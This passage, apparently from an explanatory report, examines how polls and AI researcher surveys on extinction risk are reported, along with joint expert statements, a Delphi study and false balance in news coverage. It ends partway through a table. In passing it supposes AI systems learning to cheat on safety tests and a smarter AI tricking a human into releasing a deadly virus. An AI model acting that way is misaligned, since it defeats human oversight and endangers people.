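We know of no pollster who asked about worry, priority and policy support in the same words before and after the September warnings, so it is unclear whether the three moved together. Their levels are very different. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll by the Argument in which 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. The poll was taken before the break-in and the warnings, either of which could have raised the 6%.

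Support for caution was already high. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with countries such as China. In September 2026, 73% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. The questions were worded differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell, but the polls don't suggest a sharp rise either.

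Support for a pause depends strongly on which options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose continued development. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause was between 45% and 51% in all six countries where Public First asked. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 people polled also wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

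Many people who want more caution are mainly worried about dangers other than the one Coxon and Hubinger described. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. Such standards could appeal both to someone who fears extinction and to someone who only wants to stop criminals from using chatbots, so support could rise without any change in belief about extinction.

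## How can one report accurately that some experts are alarmed?

Journalists who covered the September 2026 warnings often had room for only one figure about what AI researchers think. They could have chosen from at least five in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. All five are accurate, but they would give readers quite different impressions.

| Accurate statement | What a reader may conclude | What the reader doesn't learn |
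|---|---|---|
| The median estimate was 10% | Researchers roughly agree on 10% | About half of them said either 1% or less, or 25% or more |
| The mean estimate was 18% | A typical researcher puts the risk at nearly one in five | At least half said 10% or less |
| 51% gave at least 10% | Most researchers are alarmed | About half of that group said less than 25% |
| 26% gave at least 25% | Alarmed researchers are a minority | Another quarter said 10% or more, but less than 25% |
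| At least a quarter gave 1% or less | Many researchers dismiss the risk | Some of them may consider 1% a lot |

The mean and the two shares in the middle of the table come from Portfolio and cover 1,489 answers to all three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The median and the bottom row come from Hanania, who doesn't say which version his figures cover.

The mean depends heavily on the most worried quarter. Suppose that everyone else gave the highest answer these figures allow, which is 1% for the lowest quarter, just under 10% for the next 24%, and just under 25% for the 25% above them. They would contribute

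0.25 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.25 × 25 = 8.9 points

to a mean of 18.2. The other 9.3 points must come from the 26% who gave at least 25%, so that group's own average was at least 36%. A reporter who quotes only the mean is mostly telling readers how worried the most worried researchers are.

The group near zero is also more varied than it looks. Some answers of 0% and 1% may stand for far smaller chances, as Grace acknowledges, but other people probably do mean 1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 83 million deaths, so someone who answers 1% may be quite worried.

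### Who counts as alarmed?

Whether alarmed researchers are a minority depends on the threshold the reporter chooses. In the 2024 data, they make up 51% if "alarmed" means an estimate of at least 10%, and 26% if it means at least 25%. If it means anything above 1%, they could be as many as three quarters.

Even changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" turns the majority into a minority or an even split. The median was 10%, so no more than half of respondents gave a higher answer. The share above 10% may be well below half, because many people probably answered exactly 10%.

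Grace and colleagues mixed up "at least" and "greater than" in their paper on the 2023 survey. They wrote "at least a 10% chance" in the abstract, but in the main text they wrote that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance". The abstract's wording must be right for the 51.4% figure. That figure comes from the control version, which had a median answer of 10%, so no more than half of respondents can have answered above 10%.

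No single threshold is correct, but a reporter can make the choice matter less by giving two. Reporting that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance shows readers how quickly the share falls as the threshold rises. AI Impacts used another reasonable method when it summarised its 2023 survey, saying that "a third to a half" of participants gave 10% or more. That range covers four differently worded questions, so readers don't see only the wording that produced the most striking result.

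### How the figures went wrong

Felton (2024) reported in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey was 5%, both for the general question and for the version limited to 100 years. Those figures are the medians, and the means were about three times as high, at 16.2% and 14.4%. Kestin and Soares avoid the problem by giving the median, the mean, the number of answers and the full wording of the question.

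In January 2024 Vox explained the 5% median from the 2016 survey by saying that half of researchers considered extinction "overwhelmingly likely" and the other half thought the chance negligible. A median of 5% doesn't show such a split. If five people say 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, the median is 5% and nobody thinks extinction is likely. Further down, the article correctly reported that in the 2022 survey 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 25% gave it no chance.

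According to BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, over 1,500 researchers say there is "a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The 1,500 figure probably comes from the 2023 impact question, on which 57.8% of 2,704 people, or about 1,560, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If so, the writer reported answers of 5% or more as answers of 5%, though many of them were much higher.

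Writers also often shorten the outcome to "extinction", as the survey's own team has done. Grace and colleagues headed a section of their paper "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although the questions in that section also cover disempowerment. Grace has since warned that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. A Scientific American article that criticised the survey named both outcomes in a single sentence about the 2023 median.

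The most influential version of the survey result may be the 2023 claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, made it in a widely shared talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* and attributed the danger to our inability to control AI. Their wording matches the version of the 2022 question that asked about control, which only 162 people answered, with a median of 10%.

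The small number of answers is a weaker objection than it seems, because the margin of error is about eight points either way and the impact question, which many more people answered, gave a figure of 48%, also close to half. But the version of the question about control drew higher answers than the other questions that year. The claim also left out disempowerment, and it described all AI researchers even though about five in six of those invited hadn't replied.

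Reporters can distort one person's estimate in similar ways. In the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade" above 10%. In the article itself, the estimate is Hubinger's alone and covers the next ten years. The summary seems to combine his percentage with the deadline of Coxon, who spoke of the end of the decade but gave no number. If the risk were constant over time, a 10% chance within ten years would mean only about a 3% chance by the end of 2029, and less if the danger grows as systems improve.

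The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* covered the same estimate more carefully. It reported that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction, and that he considered the risk from current models low. These details take only a few sentences, and without them a reader could easily think that Anthropic had calculated the odds of its own product causing human extinction.

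### Two percentages in one sentence

"Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" is hard to follow even when accurate, because it puts a share of people next to a probability. A hurried reader might confuse the two and remember that researchers see a 50% chance of extinction, or that half of them expect it.

Multiplying the two percentages gives 5.1%, the lowest the mean could be, which another reader might mistake for the researchers' estimate. The mean would be that low only if 51% of people said exactly 10% and everyone else said zero. The actual mean was more than three times as high. The phrase "at least" is easy to miss, and the 51% includes people who said 90% as well as people who said 10%.

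One remedy is to write the two numbers in different forms, such as "51 of every 100 researchers who answered put the chance at one in ten or higher". The reader can picture a hundred people and then consider their answers. This wording is no less accurate than the original, but it is longer, and an editor may well want to cut it.

The phrase "some researchers" is accurate but vague. Scripps News uses it in the headline *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where it would be equally true of two people or two thousand. About 760 of the people who answered in 2024 gave at least 10%, which a reader couldn't guess from "some."

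### Showing the whole spread

A reporter with space for a graphic can show the whole range of answers. In the graphic below, each dot represents 5% of the researchers who answered in 2024.

| Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Researchers |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | ● ● ● ● ● |
| More than 1%, less than 10% | ● ● ● ● ● |
| At least 10%, less than 25% | ● ● ● ● ● |
| 25% or more | ● ● ● ● ● |

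The dots are approximate. The first row could be somewhat longer and the second shorter, because Hanania's figures show only that at least a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less. Even so, a reader can see at a glance that there is no typical answer, which is hard to convey with a median.

Experiments with bus passengers give some reason to think people can use such displays. Fernandes and colleagues found in 2018 that people chose better times to leave for a bus when they saw its possible arrival times as dots than when they saw a single predicted time. But each dot in the bus display represented an equally likely arrival time, so passengers could work out a probability by counting dots. In a display of expert opinion, each dot represents a group of people. A reader who treats it like the bus display might conclude from the five dots in the bottom row that there is a 25% chance of disaster.

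A chart's scale also affects how alarmed the experts appear. The rows above cover ranges from one percentage point at the top to 75 points at the bottom. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, about half of the answers would fall in the leftmost tenth, and the field would look mostly calm, with a few pessimists. On a logarithmic axis, which gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the step from 10% to 100%, the same answers would look more evenly spread. Hanania describes a 2022 chart of expert estimates that looks roughly even on such a scale.

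However, a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so designers who use one must either drop the people who answered 0% or give them a separate column. On the 2022 impact question, dropping them would have removed the least worried quarter of respondents.

A histogram of experts' percentage estimates should include a column for people who decline to answer. Without one, it would leave out the Nordic researchers in Omni's report who refused to give an estimate, and readers would think the experts were more willing to put a number on the risk than they were.

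### "A growing share"

Reporters can also stress that opinion is changing. In 2017 the psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton published experiments on "dynamic norms", in which they told people that a behaviour was becoming more common. Café customers who read that some Americans had begun to eat less meat were more likely to order a meatless lunch than customers who read only that some Americans ate less meat. The minority was the same size in both messages. People may adjust their behaviour to match what they expect others to do.

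Similar wording might make a minority of alarmed experts more persuasive, since readers could take growing alarm as a sign that the evidence is becoming more worrying. But the study is only weak evidence that the wording would work for AI risk, because the café customers were learning about the habits of people like themselves and choosing lunch, which is very different from deciding whether to believe a forecast about extinction.

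Wording that implies alarm has spread also needs at least two comparable surveys to support it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) introduces a new survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". One survey can't show that unease used to be rare, even if it shows that unease is widespread now. Nearly half of the respondents to the 2022 impact question already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and Portfolio presents the AI Impacts series as evidence that researchers have been worried for years.

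Some changes in the series are real but easy to exaggerate. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who would be most optimistic if AI progressed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. It would be accurate to report either that support for a much slower pace nearly doubled in a year or that fewer than one in ten researchers favoured it. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same year, so part of the increase could come from a change in who replied. The share who want society to give "much more" priority to AI safety research is a better example of a real change, because it more than doubled between 2016 and 2022 and was still about a third in 2023. Reporters could fairly call this "a growing share" up to 2022, but "a steady third" would have been fairer after that.

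### Would you board the plane?

To explain their claim, Harris and Raskin asked whether you would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers who built it told you there was a 10% chance it would crash. Many people have since repeated this comparison.

The comparison shows clearly why a danger can matter without a consensus. If the other half of the engineers put the chance of a crash at zero, the average would still be 5%, or one crash in every twenty flights. In commercial aviation, fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash. Hardly any passenger would need to know which half of the engineers was right. The comparison also helps readers tell the two percentages apart, because the share of engineers and the chance of a crash are easy to picture separately.

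The claim that some experts are alarmed holds up fairly well against non-response bias. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people in 2024. If everyone who didn't reply thought there was no risk, the roughly 760 people who put the risk at 10% or more would still be about 4% of those invited. Most airlines would ground a plane while they investigated a warning from that share of its engineers.

The main objection is that aircraft engineers have failure data, while AI researchers have no such record for extinction. Engineers know how often similar planes have crashed and have tested parts until they broke, so an engineer's 10% could come from a calculation that colleagues can check. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the AI researchers' percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, although he wants governments to regulate AI.

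Engineers can also say which part will fail. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof. When the outlet asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that making such a virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Engineers who disagree about a cracked wing could measure the crack, but Larsen and Xing have no comparable test for a system that doesn't exist yet.

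This is a good reason to trust the AI researchers' 10% less than an engineer's 10%, but it doesn't mean the plane is safe. Few people would board a new kind of aircraft if its designers had no failure data and half of them guessed that it had at least a 10% chance of crashing. A fairer comparison would therefore use an untested prototype and add that a quarter of the designers put the chance at 1% or less, though this version would probably be less memorable.

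The comparison is weaker as advice about what to do. A society that gives up advanced AI may lose medicines and a great deal of wealth, which is much more than a passenger loses by wasting a ticket. A cautious person also can't opt out of a technology that everyone else is building, as a passenger can by refusing to fly. The general version of the survey question has no deadline, whereas a flight lasts a few hours. Not all of these differences weaken the case for caution, since being unable to opt out is a reason for more of it.

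### Sentences a journalist could use

An accurate sentence about expert alarm should say who answered, when, what the question was and how widely the answers varied. For the 2024 survey, a reporter could write:

- "In a December 2024 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, the middle estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%. About a quarter said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and nine in ten of those invited did not reply."

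A shorter version could leave out the median and keep both ends of the range:

- "Of the AI researchers who answered a December 2024 survey, about half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment at one in ten or higher, and about a quarter put it at one in a hundred or lower."

Stories about a named expert need a different sentence, because readers have no way to tell how typical that person is. SMARTmania faced this problem with a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In one of them Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he himself considers absurdly high. The article told readers that Palisade had found its interviewees through its own contacts, and then gave the results of the AI Impacts survey. A reporter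 could do the same for Hubinger:

- "Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk. When a 2024 survey asked AI researchers about a broader danger, which included permanent disempowerment, a quarter said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more."

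## Can experts agree that the risk is serious while disagreeing on its probability?

Two experts can support the same precaution against extinction even if one thinks extinction is 25 times as likely as the other does, provided the precaution requires little sacrifice compared with the loss. As the required sacrifice grows, the less worried expert withdraws support first. Organisers of joint statements on AI risk have mostly avoided this problem by asking people to sign sentences that mention neither a probability nor a sacrifice.

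### What each expert should be willing to pay

Call the cost of a precaution *C* and the loss from extinction *L*. An expert puts the probability of extinction at *p* and thinks that the precaution would remove a fraction *r* of it. If the expert cares only about expected gains and losses, the precaution is worth having when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

To get numbers, count only the 8.3 billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, which is far less than American regulators use when they assess safety rules. *L* is then $8.3 quadrillion. Suppose that the precaution removes a hundredth of the risk, so that 25% would become 24.75%. An expert who puts the risk at 1% should support paying up to

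0.01 × 0.01 × $8.3 quadrillion = $830 billion.

The limit is about $21 trillion, or roughly a sixth of annual world output, for an expert who puts the probability at 25%, and $830 million for one who puts it at 0.001%.

| Cost of the precaution | Expert who says 25% | Expert who says 1% | Expert who says 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| $100 billion | Supports | Supports | Opposes |
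| $5 trillion | Supports | Opposes | Opposes |
| $30 trillion | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

Experts who put the risk at 25% and at 1% would both support the precaution if it costs less than $830 billion, but would disagree if it costs between $830 billion and $21 trillion. Assigning a different value to a life would change both limits, but the higher would still be 25 times the lower.

This assumes that the experts agree about how well the precaution works, and they may not. Suppose the precaution is a programme of safety tests, and the 25% expert expects AI systems to learn to cheat on them. If she thinks the tests would remove only one ten-thousandth of the risk, her limit falls to about $208 billion. If the 1% expert thinks they would remove a twentieth, his limit rises to about $4 trillion, twenty times hers, even though he is less worried. Someone who thinks a precaution would make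 things worse, perhaps by giving one government control of the technology, should refuse it even if it is free.

The result also depends heavily on *L*. If we count future generations and make *L* a thousand times larger, even the expert who puts the probability at 0.001% should pay $830 billion. With a large enough *L*, almost any probability justifies almost any cost, and many people would reject the method rather than accept that conclusion. Experts who agree on a precaution for this reason agree about how much is at stake, so the public learns little from their agreement about how dangerous AI is.

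ABC News found that the experts it interviewed wanted governments to regulate AI whether or not they believed forecasts of extreme risk. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned that they could still disagree over the specifics. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions".

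### The sentence of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and calls for no specific government action. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and how to prevent them. Hendrycks thought a list of 30 proposed measures would dilute the message.

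Almost anyone who takes the risk at all seriously could sign a statement calling it a priority. A government that spent $500 million on a problem might well call it a priority, and even the expert who puts the probability of extinction at 0.001% supports spending that much on AI risk.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the one-sentence statement by the day of its release, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety first showed it to a few prominent experts, and it then spread to staff at several AI companies. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

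A reader can learn little about dissent from the list of signatories. Roose noted that LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, had not signed, but someone whose name is missing may have refused, never replied or never been asked. The Center labels each signatory as either an AI scientist or another notable figure, and it puts Amodei among the scientists and Altman among the notable figures, with Bill Gates and a member of Congress. A reporter who wants to count the experts who signed would therefore have to go through the names.

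The press release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is a stronger claim than the one people signed. The signatories compared priorities, and a person can give two dangers similar priority while thinking one much less likely. Someone might do so because governments already spend heavily on preventing nuclear war and very little on preventing an AI disaster.

### The prohibition of 2025

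The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, goes much further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific agreement that developers will do it safely and keep control, and with strong public support. It doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, what research would have to stop now, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. If AI researchers remain as divided as they were in the AI Impacts survey, the requirement for scientific agreement could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

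A person could sign out of concern about jobs alone, without expecting extinction, because the preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "even potential human extinction". The preamble also describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most". An AI system could meet the announcement's definition years before it met the preamble's.

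Signatories have publicly disagreed about what they signed. In the announcement, Stuart Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would only require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of these people are presumably not AI experts, and the site has no way to record experts who rejected the statement. Even so, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in the announcement that "experts want to ban it". Hinton and Bengio signed both this statement and the 2023 one, but the announcement names none of the three company heads who signed in 2023. If they declined, that would make sense, because a ban would harm their companies far more than a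 sentence about priorities did.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, recounts the argument that followed. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that people found the statement pleasant to sign only because it left out the policy. He argued that any real version would need a global body with enormous power, and he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out plans afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to demands to end child labour, made before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce.

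Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, because he objected to the "until proven safe" condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had imagined that the drafters included the condition to appeal to people like Ball. If he was right about their motive, a condition they added to widen support led one of the statement's main critics to speak out.

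Their dispute is mostly about *C* and *r*. Thezvi points out that many of the loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so they should lose almost nothing in that time under a reasonable version of the ban. Ball thinks enforcement would be burdensome from the start and dangerous in itself. They could agree exactly on the probability of extinction and still disagree about the statement. Organisers can reduce the burden by asking for less, as the signatories of an open letter did in July 2026 when they urged the US government to build tools for pacing AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

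### Longer documents with many authors

The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular policy, so its many contributors don't have to agree on one. They could agree in 2026 that current systems cannot take control of humanity, because that is a finding about the present. The 2025 edition recorded disagreement about the future. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. This last group reasons much like the 1% expert above. Readers learn more from this description than from a list of signatures, but they don't learn how many experts hold each view.

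In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others co-authored a paper on an intelligence explosion. In May, Clark (2026) had estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Writing a paper together doesn't commit his co-authors to that estimate, or Clark to Hinton's 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Co-authors can settle a disagreement by softening or cutting a sentence, and readers see only the final version.

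### A panel of 272 experts

A Delphi study avoids some of these problems. Experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again, so they can change their minds without deferring to someone famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

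The team gave the experts a list of 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, as well as unquantified harms such as a global collapse of democracy.

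A million deaths would be one in every 8,300 people. The same level of the scale also included an "existential threat to humanity", so we can't tell from the answers how much of the probability is for extinction. During testing, the team had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

Experts considered two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

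| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that conflicts with human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and even with them every risk had at least a 5% chance. The team didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and adding these figures together wouldn't give it, because a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings.

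Probability estimates depend heavily on how strictly a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. Tournament participants gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% that this would happen by 2030. The tournaments also used different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between the results.

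The panel agreed more about who should act than about how likely disaster is. For most risks, experts assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The team counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched the median exactly. Many of the ratings for developers met this standard. The team did not apply this test to the probabilities, and experts "diverge sharply" over how much weight to give catastrophe. They disagreed most about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and AI that conflicts with human goals.

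This is the best direct evidence that experts can agree on part of a response without agreeing on a probability. But "responsible" covered being able to address a risk, having a duty to address it, and having helped cause it. The team also left the pragmatic measures undefined because it worried that a specific budget would influence the answers. Two experts who both thought such measures would halve a risk might have been imagining quite different laws.

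Experts also disagreed about which risks worry them most. Each expert chose three of the 24 risks, so each risk would have received 12.5% if they had chosen at random. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of experts, only about twice that rate. Concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) followed, then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Nearly four in five experts left dangerous capabilities out of their top three, although it had the highest average chance of catastrophe.

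The panel's probabilities are poor estimates of what AI researchers in general think, because the panel was not a random sample. To qualify, people needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI governance or risk, and some nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may worry more than other experts, particularly about the subjects they chose to study.

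### Does a shared text conceal too much?

The 2023 statement's vague wording drew criticism from the start. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI supported reducing any extinction risk but said that the statement was bound to cause alarm and should have explained what its authors feared. The same criticism applies to survey items such as Field's, in which just over three quarters of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

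The Center answers that the statement had a limited purpose. In the preamble, it says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts share that concern. A short statement suits that purpose because each extra clause gives somebody a reason not to sign. This is a good defence of its wording, but it doesn't justify quoting the statement as evidence that experts agree on how likely extinction is.

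A list of signatures is good evidence that serious people hold a view, but almost no evidence of how common the view is, because it doesn't show how many experts saw the statement without signing it. The 350 names on the 2023 statement could be most of the experts who saw it or a small fraction of them, and adding more names wouldn't settle which. Signatures can also undercount agreement. According to *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, some safety researchers declined to sign another statement in favour of a ban even though they agreed with it.

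Other critics thought the executives who signed the 2023 statement were advertising. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be more hype. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* replies that most heads of the largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, dismiss or play down extinction, and that the industry broadly opposed a Californian bill on AI safety. This makes a coordinated industry campaign unlikely, though it can't show whether any particular executive was sincere.

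In climate science, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had played down extreme possibilities in its search for agreement. Its sea-level projections that year left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not yet model them well enough to agree on a number. A reader could easily have mistaken the top of the published range for the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to describe the range of its members' views alongside the consensus, including where they had disagreed.

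The AI statements don't capture the most extreme views on either side. People who share LeCun's view would not sign the 2023 sentence, and readers of the 2025 statement could not tell that Soares, who supports it, thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Thezvi reports that Soares would have written a different statement but backed this one anyway. Giving up precision for a larger coalition is sensible for a campaigner, but it hides his more specific view from readers.

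Organisers of a joint statement could show much of the disagreement among signatories without changing a word of the text. They could ask each signatory for their probability of extinction from AI and the most expensive policy they would support, then publish the spread of answers next to the names. Some people would refuse, and the organisers could report how many.

### How the public received the 2023 sentence

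The public also split over the sentence, and many who rejected it objected to the comparison. In a Rethink Priorities poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then put the same sentence to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, probably between 300 and 370 people, since two people made up 0.6% of that group.

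Among dissenters, 36% said that other problems mattered more, which was the most common reason. Many named pandemics or nuclear war, which the sentence itself mentions, and many others named climate change. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Younger dissenters gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%).

Of the dissenters, 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet, including 7.9% who also said other problems mattered more. One person said Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities was struck that many people treated the lack of a current threat as a complete argument, as if a danger needs no preparation until it arrives. About 9% mentioned AI's benefits, while only 2.9% dismissed the risk as science fiction.

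These answers make the 26% hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI might well cause extinction, but that climate change will do more harm sooner, could reject the sentence and still support spending on AI safety. Rethink Priorities points out that readers may take "alongside" to mean that AI matters exactly as much as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same general class, or only that governments should include it among the risks they work on. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give opposite answers. A pollster could measure how much the comparison affects answers by showing half of a sample a version of the sentence that doesn't mention pandemics and nuclear war.

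## When does quoting both sides mislead readers about AI extinction risk?

Most people hear about AI extinction risk from the news, where reporters often quote one expert who is alarmed and one who isn't. This misleads readers when one view is much more common than the other, or when most experts hold a view somewhere in between. Whether quoting both is fair depends on which claim the two experts are disputing.

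### How balance distorted climate news

A reporter on deadline often can't check whether a scientist is right, but can usually find someone who disagrees and quote both. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that the space each side gets may be a layperson's only evidence of where expert support lies, so a reader can reasonably infer equal support from equal space and be misled by the story.

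Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often American newspapers balanced opposing views on climate change. They sampled 636 stories about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal. Of the 340 stories that discussed whether humans contribute to warming, more than half gave "roughly equal attention" to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations explain all of the warming.

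McAllister, Daly and colleagues repeated the exercise with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries and found far less of this kind of balance (*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, 2021).

| How the article explained warming | 1988–2002 (340 articles) | 2005–2019 (2,662 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human contribution | 6% | Under 1% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35% | 90% |
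| Both views about equally | 53% | 6% |
| Emphasis on doubt about the human contribution | 6% | 4% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable because the later study included letters and opinion pieces, which are usually one-sided. Balance in ordinary news stories may therefore have fallen less than the table suggests, but the drop from 53% to 6% is probably too large for this difference to explain all of it. McAllister and colleagues also cite research from 2017 showing that journalists had begun to quote people who deny human-caused warming mainly to explain why they are wrong. Coverage was less accurate in some conservative papers, including Britain's Daily Mail and Canada's National Post.

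The 2004 study also measured how newspapers covered what to do about warming, and it treated immediate, mandatory action as the scientific consensus. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that false balance was a real problem but objects that this part of the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection doesn't affect the figures in the table, which cover only the causes of warming, but it matters a great deal for AI, where much of the argument is about what to do.

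### Quotations can outweigh a tally

Weight-of-evidence reporting is meant to solve the problem by telling readers how many experts agree with each quoted view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers use that information. He gave each of 393 Americans one of four statements on which a panel of leading economists had voted.

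| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
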